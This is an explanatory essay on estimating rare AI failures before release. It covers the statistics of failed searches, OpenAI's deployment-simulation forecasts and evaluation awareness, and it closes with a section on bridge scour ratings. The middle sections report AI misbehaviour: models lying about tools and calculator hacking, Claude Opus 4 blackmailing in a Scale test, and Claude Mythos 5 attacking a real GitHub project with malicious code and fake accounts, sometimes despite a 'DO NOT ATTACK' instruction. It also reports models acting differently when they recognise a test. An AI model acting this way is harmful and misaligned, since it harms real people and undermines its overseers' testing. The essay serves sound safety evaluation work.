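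When failures are rare, it is hard to tell even whether their rate has risen or fallen. In the token-comparison case that Reichherzer and colleagues studied, 2,000 outputs from the model before training and 2,000 from after it typically contained no failures, so these samples could not show whether the training had worked. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand outputs to show that it had. With only 4,096 outputs, amplifying the difference between the two versions gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, though Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of that accuracy to luck. The comparison also requires a failure that the evaluator has already defined, so it cannot discover new ones.

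### What a failed search proves

When a search finds nothing, either the failure doesn't exist or the search couldn't reach it. Lee and colleagues say this of the encounters in which they found no near collision. Kaur shows how to weigh the two explanations. Let q₁ be the chance that the search produces a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

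(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

To work out how much a failed search lowers the odds that a system is unsafe, an evaluator needs the attack success rate against both unsafe and acceptable systems. Suppose a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems. If it succeeds against 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing lowers the odds ninefold. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones, finding nothing lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five independent searches that all find nothing lower them by a factor of 7.6. If it succeeds against 90% of acceptable ones, no number of failed searches changes the odds.

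A search for failures might succeed even against acceptable systems because its grader raises false alarms, or because it creates conditions so extreme that almost any system would fail.

Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as a separate trial. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first.

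To measure q₁, evaluators need systems they know to be unsafe, and planting faults is a practical way to create them. They also need acceptable systems to measure q₀. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable unsafe models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

Suppose the coding agent's evaluators think there is a 50% chance that it has a serious data-loss fault. They try their search on ten versions of the agent with planted data-loss faults and ten versions that they consider acceptable. The search reports a fault in six of the faulty versions and one of the acceptable ones, so they estimate q₁ at 0.6 and q₀ at 0.1. If the search then finds nothing in the real agent, the odds of a fault fall from 1 to 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. A second independent search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 16%.

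These estimates are rough because ten versions is a small sample. Six successes in ten are compatible with a q₁ as low as 26%, in which case the first failed search would lower the probability only to 45%.

The planted faults may also differ in kind from the real one. Suppose all ten depend on the wording of the user's request, and the search never simulates an outage. With the real outage fault, the search would find a failure no more often than it does with an acceptable agent. Both q₁ and q₀ would be 0.1, so repeated searches that found nothing would not change the probability of that fault. The measured q₁ is also too high if the real agent recognises the test and behaves better than the versions with planted faults did.

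### Realistic tests can do harm

Evaluators need to give an agent realistic tools, data and permissions to see how it would behave in use, but these also let it do real damage during the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

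Evaluators can limit the damage a test might cause by giving the agent disposable copies of data, false credentials or tools that only simulate actions, but these precautions can change its behaviour. For example, if a delete command reports success without deleting anything, the agent will still see the files when it next looks. It may try again, or conclude that something is wrong and stop, and in either case the evaluator doesn't see what would have happened in real use.

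AgentCheck involves the same trade-off. Once the agent departs from the recorded run, live tools let the evaluator see the consequences of its choices. But any deletion from then on is real, unless the developer has connected the tools to a copy.

The coding agent's evaluator can't switch off the real storage service because customers are using it, so the 299 outage sessions have to run on a copy, which is likely to be smaller and less busy. A copy may stop all at once when the evaluator disconnects it, whereas the real service might slow down, leave some files out of its listings and recover in stages. If the agent deletes data only during a partial recovery, it will delete nothing in the sessions on the copy, and the evaluator will underestimate the risk.

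## Replaying real use, and models that recognise a test

Evaluators can stage only the conditions that someone has thought of. A developer whose product is already in use can also draw tests from its records of what users asked and what the product's tools returned. Deployment simulation uses the openings of these past conversations to test a model before release. The tests can then include conditions that nobody thought to test, provided those conditions occurred before and left a trace in the records.

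### The five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out how OpenAI does this:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
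4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that an automated grader will use for each kind, and count how often the grader flags a reply. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

Comparing the forecast with the outcome after release shows how far to trust the next forecast, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that the grader never recognises. That failure will be missing from both the forecast and the recorded outcome, so the two will agree.

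The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the replay can't show errors that build up over many replies. OpenAI's researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### Forecasts for GPT-5 models

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with file attachments, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tools.

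The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, 2026, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures they compared the method with, both of which had made the method look better than it was.

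One of these comparisons used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Developers commonly use such prompts to decide whether a model is safe to release. The comparison covered disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

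Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time. Without extremism, replaying real use was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. When small changes are also counted, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27.

The forecast rates were also close to the real ones on the whole. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to get when some categories are a hundred times as common as others. A developer who assumed that each rate would stay the same would also rank the common failures above the rare ones.

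Deployment simulation did not beat that simple assumption overall. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and the simulation's forecasts were better in 8 of those. They were better in only 3 of the 9 categories whose rates changed less. The large changes matter most for a release decision, but the developer doesn't know in advance which categories will have them.

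The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which would be useful to know before a release. It failed on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted a fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

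Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers ran the automated search in step three after that release and say it would have found the problem beforehand. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common.

The search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment, and the researchers had worked out beforehand what finding none would prove. They assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds, and that the search would find any that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A failure in 1 of every 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in the sample of 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The statistics are sound, but the conclusion depends on the search never missing a failure that appears at least ten times, and calculator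 hacking is the main evidence for that.

### Unfaithful surroundings and changing users

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because users ask the new model for different things. The researchers separated these two causes after GPT-5.4's release by replaying the openings of its real conversations to it. This replay used the requests GPT-5.4's users actually made, so any difference from the real failure rate comes from differences between the replay and the product. They also compared this replay with the original forecast, which used openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. Both used the same model and replay setup, so any difference between their results comes from the openings.

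Suppose the forecast is 4 failures per 100,000 replies, the replay of the model's own conversations gives 5, and the real rate is 20. The forecast is five times too low. The surroundings account for a factor of 4 (20/5) and the changed requests for a factor of 1.25 (5/4). In other cases the two errors go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

The largest errors arose mainly because the test environment differed from real use. If it had matched exactly, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it.

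This is good news for similar releases, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But each GPT-5 model was fairly similar to the one before, and the researchers warn against expecting the same accuracy when a model gains major new abilities.

The mix of requests also changes while a model is in use. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but the researchers now think openings from the most recent weeks may give better forecasts than openings from a long period.

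### Replaying agents with simulated tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. The developer usually can't restore all of them, and giving an unreleased agent access to live systems would be dangerous.

OpenAI's researchers had a second language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which employees had worked with the company's coding agent running GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The simulating model had four aids:

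- the record of the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, which is about what guessing would give. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misalignment were also close to the real ones.

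This test covers typical sessions, and almost all of those take place while everything works, so it provides little evidence about whether the simulator behaves correctly in an unusual state. The record of the original session helps most here because the simulator can use it to reproduce a past service failure in the replay. The researchers consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misalignment. The record helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one, because the simulator then has to invent the responses.

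The evaluator of the invented coding agent could replay 1 million sessions from a month's records. About 50 of them would include a storage outage. With a 1 in 100 chance of deletion in each of those, the evaluator would have only about a 40% chance of seeing any deletion. If the evaluator instead searched the records for storage errors and replayed all 500 outage sessions from that month, the chance would be over 99%. The records would also show how storage behaves in an outage, so nobody would have to guess.

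Even so, the replay could go wrong if the new agent asks for a folder that the old agent never opened. The simulator may look it up through its read-only connection to the storage service. The service is working again, so it would return a normal list of files, and the agent would see no sign of an outage.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Evaluators outside OpenAI can't use its private records, so its researchers repeated the experiment with the public WildChat conversations, whose users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations to each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, against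 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models. WildChat openings led GPT-5.1 to calculator hacking about as often as real use did, even though the conversations are older than the behaviour, so old conversations can reveal faults that appeared later. Ninety-five percent of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

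The forecasts were much worse for the six categories most relevant to agents, where errors were about 37 times as large by one measure. WildChat is of little use for these categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. An evaluator could replay all of WildChat to the invented coding agent without the agent ever using a storage service.

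Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can reveal, for example, that the model knew a statement was false. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning from the grader only raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

They also ranked models from several companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their WildChat replies. For 11 models, the ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an auditing tool that stages high-stakes situations (the rank correlation was 0.97). Models that make fewer everyday mistakes may also be safer when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly count everyday mistakes too, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation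 is right.

### Failures too rare or too new for a replay

Even a million replays will probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. An evaluator would need 30 million replays to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its own experiments at about 1 failure in 200,000 messages. The invented agent's failure is ten times rarer than that, if a session counts as one message.

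OpenAI's researchers suggest that future versions of the method could oversample risky conversations, as in importance sampling. That would help with failures that past conversations can trigger, but not with new abilities, because people had no reason to ask the old model for things it couldn't do. If only the latest version of the coding agent had permission to delete stored files, none of the old sessions would contain a request that leads it to use that permission.

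### Measuring evaluation awareness

Replays have another advantage over most tests, which is that they look like real use. This matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measures evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- A separate copy of the model reads a finished session and classifies it as real use or a test.
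- A monitor checks whether the model's own reasoning mentions that someone may be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
- A monitor looks for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader wants to see.

| Measure | Real use | Replays | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
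| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Replays are far closer to real use than ordinary tests by all three measures. The classifier recognised ordinary tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

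The alignment figures combine results from very different tests. The 26.8% covers 15 tests of whether a model schemes against its developers. One of these, about sabotaging safety research, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 sessions, and the model mentioned a test of its alignment in 43.7% of those 6,000. In eight of the other 14 tests, the model never mentioned a test of its alignment.

The measures also capture different things. The classifier shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but while working, the model may never consider whether it is being tested. The monitors read only the model's written reasoning, so they can miss recognition that the model doesn't write down.

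### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use. A monitor in the same study also rated how much the model's awareness influenced its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and below 0.001 in real conversations. That suggests an effect, but the ratings are one model's assessment of another's written reasoning. To measure the effect, an evaluator has to change only whether the model thinks it is in a test.

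It is hard to disguise a test without changing other things that could affect the model's behaviour. In 2025, testers at the data company Scale gave Claude Opus 4 a set of fictional office emails that offered it a chance to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer. According to Scale's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*, the model recognised the test even after the testers had changed all the names. They then added unrelated emails and made the evidence of an affair subtler, and after a few more rounds the model no longer mentioned a test in its reasoning. But if its behaviour had also changed, the testers could not have told whether the disguise or the less obvious blackmail material was responsible.

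Without a controlled comparison, a good result is ambiguous. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on whether recent Claude models would undermine safety research. UK AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of the evaluation.

### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

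In the most serious run, the model noticed that a machine on the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that an outside project on GitHub was part of the exercise, as Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes. It submitted malicious code to the project, and when the maintainer rejected it, the model created fake accounts to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the session ran out of time. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

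The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were not real. If so, the incident might be weak evidence of how the model treats people it knows to be real. In August the institute was still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

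### The institute's replays

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for the institute. In long sessions, the agent's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point when the model was about to submit the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it from the same point whether an attack would do harm and whether the exercise allowed it.

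With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But the additions did not lower the attack rate, and even with all 16, the model carried on with the attack in every sample.

They then added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31% for the true rate. The prohibition was far more effective than any amount of information about the victim, but a system that ignores such a prohibition even 3% of the time is dangerous.

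If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. Järviniemi and colleagues think the results instead support "motivated reasoning", in which the model arrives at whatever conclusion lets it continue. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants also have these files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's answers. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion.

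In many attacks, the model did not explicitly reason about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

The replays were also simulations, a weakness that is hard to avoid. The model may have answered a direct question as expected and still doubted that the maintainer was real. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They found the same gap between answers and actions in five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

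### Anthropic's reading

Anthropic ran its own replays and found that a warning could prevent the attack if it came early enough. As Infobae reports, the model started the attack in 83% of replays. When researchers edited its notes before the attack to say that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%.

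Anthropic calls this "momentum". The model concluded from its own progress notes that its approach had already been approved, so it discounted later signs of harm. Anthropic described the fake accounts as a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its own tests, but said the model was trying to complete its assigned task throughout and had no goals of its own.

Timing may partly explain why the two sets of results differ. The institute added its information when the model was about to submit the malicious code and had presumably settled on its plan, so its experiment may also have measured the model's tendency to continue what it had started. But the wording of the additions differed too, and neither experiment shows how much of the difference comes from timing. An evaluator who wants to know whether a warning will stop an agent should try it at several points in the session, because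 a warning that works at the start may have almost no effect an hour later.

### Why newer models attacked less

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other models started the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. The institute also found improvement, and saw no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5 in its replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether training has made the newer models safer or the models are better at noticing a test.

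Järviniemi and colleagues think the second explanation may account for part of Opus 5.5's result. In its reasoning, the model more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that reason this way generally don't attack. Newer models don't always behave better. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

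Evaluation awareness can therefore distort a result in either direction. A model may attack because it thinks its target is simulated, or hold back because it thinks someone is checking its alignment. An evaluator who measures only whether a model recognises a test can't tell which it will do.

The institute recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Some models describe real use as a simulation, and a model can have good grounds for this mistake. Anthropic reports separate incidents in which it told Claude that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

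Good behaviour in a test deserves less trust if the model recognises the test. Suppose the invented coding agent recognises 80% of replayed outages as tests, and in those it deletes data in 1 session in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. Its deletion rate across the replays will be 0.28% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%), compared with 1% in real outages. The chance that 500 outage replays contain no deletions will be about 25%, compared with less than 1% if the agent recognised none of them.

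The evaluator could check for this by randomly assigning outage sessions to two groups, one with realistic customer names and the other with obvious placeholders. If the agent deleted data in 1% of the realistic sessions and 0.1% of the placeholder sessions, the evaluator would need about 1,100 independent replays in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would require over four months' worth of real outages, unless the evaluator replayed each one several times.

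## How bridges are rated for floods that inspectors cannot watch

Unlike AI evaluators, who can replay a recorded outage imperfectly, bridge engineers can't replay a flood on a bridge that is in use. During a real flood, they can't see what the water is doing to the foundations, so they calculate the likely damage and rate each bridge on the result. By the end of 2005, US highway agencies had rated nearly 300,000 bridges with known foundations, according to the National Cooperative Highway Research Program's *Quantifying Risk of Scour Failure*.

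### Holes that refill

Scour, the erosion of a riverbed by flowing water, is the most common cause of bridge failure. The Idaho Transportation Department's *Plans of Action for Scour Critical Bridges* (2004) divides it into three parts. Over many years, a river lowers its whole bed if it carries away more sediment than it brings. In contraction scour, floodwater speeds up where a bridge narrows the channel and strips material from most of the bed there. In local scour, water piles up against each pier and swirls around its base, digging a hole.

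Many of these holes are temporary. If the flood is strong enough to move sediment on the riverbed upstream of the bridge, the hole deepens as the water rises and fills with sediment as the water falls. In sand or gravel, scour can reach its full depth within hours, and an inspector who arrives a few days after the flood may find a normal-looking bed. *Bridge Scour Screening Guidelines* (Sixta and Holste, 2025), written for the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns many bridges over canals, points out that repeated surveys of the channel can miss the holes for the same reason.

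Scour brought down the New York State Thruway bridge over Schoharie Creek in 1987. According to *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data* (Wirkijowski and Moon, 2020), the collapse prompted the earliest work on how scour develops and the first national collection of bridge failure data. The National Bridge Scour Evaluation Program followed in 1988, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has required states to evaluate their bridges over water ever since. In the three states that Wirkijowski and Moon studied, more than 80% of these bridges had still not been evaluated in 1992, and the states finished only in the late 2000s. Bridges continued to fail in the meantime, and seven people died in March 1995 when scour destroyed the Interstate 5 bridges near Coalinga, California.

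### From a flood to a rating

A full evaluation has four steps:

1. Choose a flood. California's transportation department, Caltrans, uses the 100-year flood for scour analysis and a larger one, between the 200-year and 500-year floods, as a check.
2. Calculate how deep that flood would scour the bed. Engineers add the three parts together as if each occurred independently, which usually overstates the total.
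3. Compare this depth with the foundation and judge whether the bridge would stay stable.
4. Assign a code.

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so a bridge that stands for 75 years has about a 53% chance of being exposed to at least one flood that size or larger (1 − 0.99⁷⁵).

The calculation depends heavily on details of the site. Faster water and wider piers produce deeper holes. If the current strikes a long, wall-shaped pier at 45 degrees instead of head-on, the hole can be up to 3.5 times as deep. If the water submerges the bridge's superstructure, the flow underneath can double or triple the scour.

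Suppose a pier stands on piles that reach 30 feet below the riverbed. Engineers expect the river to lower its bed by 3 feet over the bridge's life, and the chosen flood to remove another 5 feet by contraction scour and 10 feet by local scour. They then have to decide whether the 12 feet of pile left in the ground would hold the bridge up.

Lwin (2012), in *Guidance on Applying Risk Based, Data Driven Decision-Making Process*, expects hydraulic modelling for bridges on interstate highways but accepts a simpler assessment of stream stability for a small local bridge with little traffic. The Bureau of Reclamation's screening is also qualitative and relies mostly on plans, maintenance history and inspection reports. A rating of "stable" may therefore come from a detailed calculation or from an engineer's judgement based on documents.

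### Item 113 and its successor

Until the end of 2025, agencies recorded the result as a single character in Item 113 of the National Bridge Inventory, a federal database. *Revision of Coding Guide, Item 113* (Cooper, 2001) set out the final wording of the codes. The right-hand column shows the codes' nearest equivalents in the new system, mostly based on the conversion table that Sixta and Holste made for their agency's bridges.

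| Item 113 code | Meaning | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Foundations on dry land, well above floods | A |
| 8 | Stable, with scour above the top of the footing | A |
| 7 | Countermeasures in place for an existing problem | B |
| 6 | Not evaluated | 0, E or U |
| 5 | Stable, with scour within the depth of the footing or piles | A |
| 4 | Stable, but exposed foundations need protection | A |
| 3 | Unstable according to the scour evaluation | C or D |
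| 2 | Unstable because of extensive scour found at the site | C or D |
| 1 | Failure imminent, bridge closed | C or D |
| 0 | Failed and closed | None |
| U | Foundation unknown, not evaluated | U |

Two further codes cover bridges that don't cross water (N) and unevaluated bridges over tidal water that engineers consider low risk (T).

Codes 0 to 3 make a bridge "scour critical". Code 3 is unusual because a bridge can receive it without visible damage. The inventory separately rates the condition of the substructure, the part of the bridge that carries its weight to the ground. Cooper's memo requires that rating to agree with the scour code, Item 113, when the code is 2 or lower, but not when it is 3. For example, a bridge in Limestone County, Texas, had a code of 3 while inspectors rated its substructure as good. Both ratings could be correct, since the substructure rating describes the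 bridge today and the scour code describes it in a flood that has not happened.

Code 6 means that nobody has evaluated the bridge yet, while code U means that engineers can't evaluate it in the normal way because they don't know how deep its foundation goes. NCHRP's *Phase II Final Report* found that almost half of the states had more than a thousand bridges with foundations of unknown depth, and that over 1,500 such bridges nationwide were built in 2000 or later.

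FHWA became stricter about code U over time. It had earlier told owners to flag these bridges for monitoring, but Cooper's revision called for a plan of action until engineers could determine the risk. In 2008 FHWA announced that after November 2010 it would assume that bridges with unknown foundations were scour critical. Owners could still remove the code by finding out more about a foundation. *Additional Guidance for Assessment of Bridges Over Waterways with Unknown Foundations* (Lwin, 2009) allowed them to infer enough to move the bridge to code 6, evaluate it and then give it a proper rating.

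Engineers can also measure the depth of the foundation. In the most accurate and widely applicable test, they strike the exposed part of the bridge with a hammer and lower a receiver down a borehole beside it. The signal arrives later and weaker once the receiver passes the bottom of the foundation. NCHRP's *Phase II Appendices* put the test's operating cost at $2,000 to $2,500.

FHWA's *Specifications for the National Bridge Inventory* (2022) replaced Item 113 with item B.AP.03, "Scour Vulnerability". Its codes are:

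- A: stable
- B: stable only while designed countermeasures keep working
- C: scour critical, with temporary countermeasures
- D: scour critical, with no working countermeasures
- 0: not evaluated
- E: not evaluated, with temporary countermeasures
- U: not evaluated because the foundation is unknown

The old guide expired on December 31, 2025, according to FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the Specification for the National Bridge Inventory*, so no later inspection should use it. FHWA's *SNBI Data Validation Logic* (2025) still allows temporary codes in the data that agencies submit in 2026 and 2027, but not from 2028.

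The new item no longer distinguishes predicted instability from observed damage, because the old codes 3 and 2 both become C or D. Inspectors now record observed scour in a separate item, B.C.11, on a scale from 0 to 9. Sixta and Holste treat codes 0, E and U as temporary and want agencies to replace them, ideally within six months. They also allow an A for a bridge with an unknown foundation if it would be stable even on the worst plausible one, normally a shallow footing.

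### Turning ratings into probabilities

NCHRP's guidelines on unknown foundations help owners decide which bridges justify the cost of an investigation. To write them, NCHRP needed the chance that a bridge will fail, which a code doesn't give. It started from HYRISK, an existing method for ranking bridges by expected losses from scour.

The evaluator combines the conditions of the substructure and the channel into a vulnerability grade from 0 to 9, which stands in for the missing scour rating. The evaluator then uses the type of road and the size of the waterway opening to estimate how often floodwater will overtop the bridge. A table converts these two results into an annual probability of failure.

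The original probabilities came from three experts and were far too high. Applied to all 356,378 bridges over water, they implied 60,511 scour failures a year, or about one bridge in six. Officials in 25 states reported about 33 failures a year among 161,000 bridges, or about 1 in 5,000. The experts' figures were good enough to rank bridges, but an owner who used them to decide how much to spend would have spent far too much.

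NCHRP multiplied every figure by 0.00121 to match the reported failures, then raised the figures for grades 1 to 4 because it thought the most vulnerable bridges were likelier to fail than the scaled numbers implied. The final table implies about 109 failures a year. Here it is, converted to expected failures per million bridges per year:

| Vulnerability grade | Overtopped less than once in 100 years | Every 11–100 years | Every 3–10 years | More often |
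|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imminent failure) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 (critical scour) | 5,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 (serious scour) | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 4 (advanced scour) | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 |
| 5 (minor scour) | 7 | 8 | 40 | 70 |
| 6 (minor deterioration) | 180 | 250 | 400 | 500 |
| 7 (good condition) | 180 | 250 | 400 | 500 |
| 8 (very good condition) | 4 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
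| 9 (excellent condition) | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The evaluator compares the result with a minimum performance level, which is stricter for more important roads. This limit is 100 failures per million bridges per year for principal arterials, 500 for rural minor arterials and major collectors (roads that link local streets to main routes), and 2,000 for local roads. A bridge that reaches or exceeds its limit needs a foundation investigation. Bridges on principal arterials, evacuation routes or routes to emergency services need one whatever their result.

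NCHRP's *Scour Management Case Studies* tested the method on bridges whose foundations were known. One, built in 1938, carries a rural minor arterial over Pala Creek in California. Its substructure was in fair condition but its banks were failing, which gave it a grade of 4 and an estimate of 500 per million. Because that was not below the bridge's limit of 500, the guidelines would have called for an investigation. This was correct, since a full evaluation had already given the bridge a code of 3.

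The Limestone County bridge, also a code 3, passed because its substructure and channel were both in good condition. That gave it a grade of 7 and an estimated annual failure risk of 250 in a million, below the limit of 500. But a final check on costs showed that countermeasures were probably still worthwhile. Over the bridge's remaining 47 years, the annual risk adds up to a 1.2% chance of failure. NCHRP put the cost of a failure at about $11.3 million, over 80% of it from a year of detours, so the expected loss was about $131,500. Countermeasures would cost about $50,000. Investigating the foundation and analysing the scour would cost about $15,000, so the guidelines recommended doing that first.

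### Why a worse bridge can get a better number

In the middle of the table, a bridge in better condition can get a higher estimate. Among bridges that floods overtop every 11 to 100 years, one in "good condition" (grade 7) gets 250 per million, while one with "minor scour" (grade 5) gets 8 per million.

The rows probably follow the codes of Item 113, where 5 means that engineers evaluated the bridge and found it stable, and 6 means that nobody has evaluated it. NCHRP's appendices label one row "6 or U". An unevaluated bridge should get a higher figure than one known to be stable, because it might belong to a much worse group. Suppose one in five unevaluated bridges has serious scour, at 1,300 per million, and the rest belong in grade 5, at 8 per million. The average would be about 266, close to the 250 in the table. The high figure for code 7 also makes sense, because that code marks a bridge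 with a known problem.

But bridges with unknown foundations get their grades from visible condition, and on that scale 6 and 7 are better than 5. Damage to the bank at the Limestone County bridge would make the bridge look safer. If the bank were undermined (a channel rating of 4 instead of 7), the bridge's grade would fall from 7 to 5, but its estimated risk would also drop, from 250 to 8 per million. The expected loss over 47 years would fall from $131,500 to about $4,200, and the guidelines would no longer recommend countermeasures.

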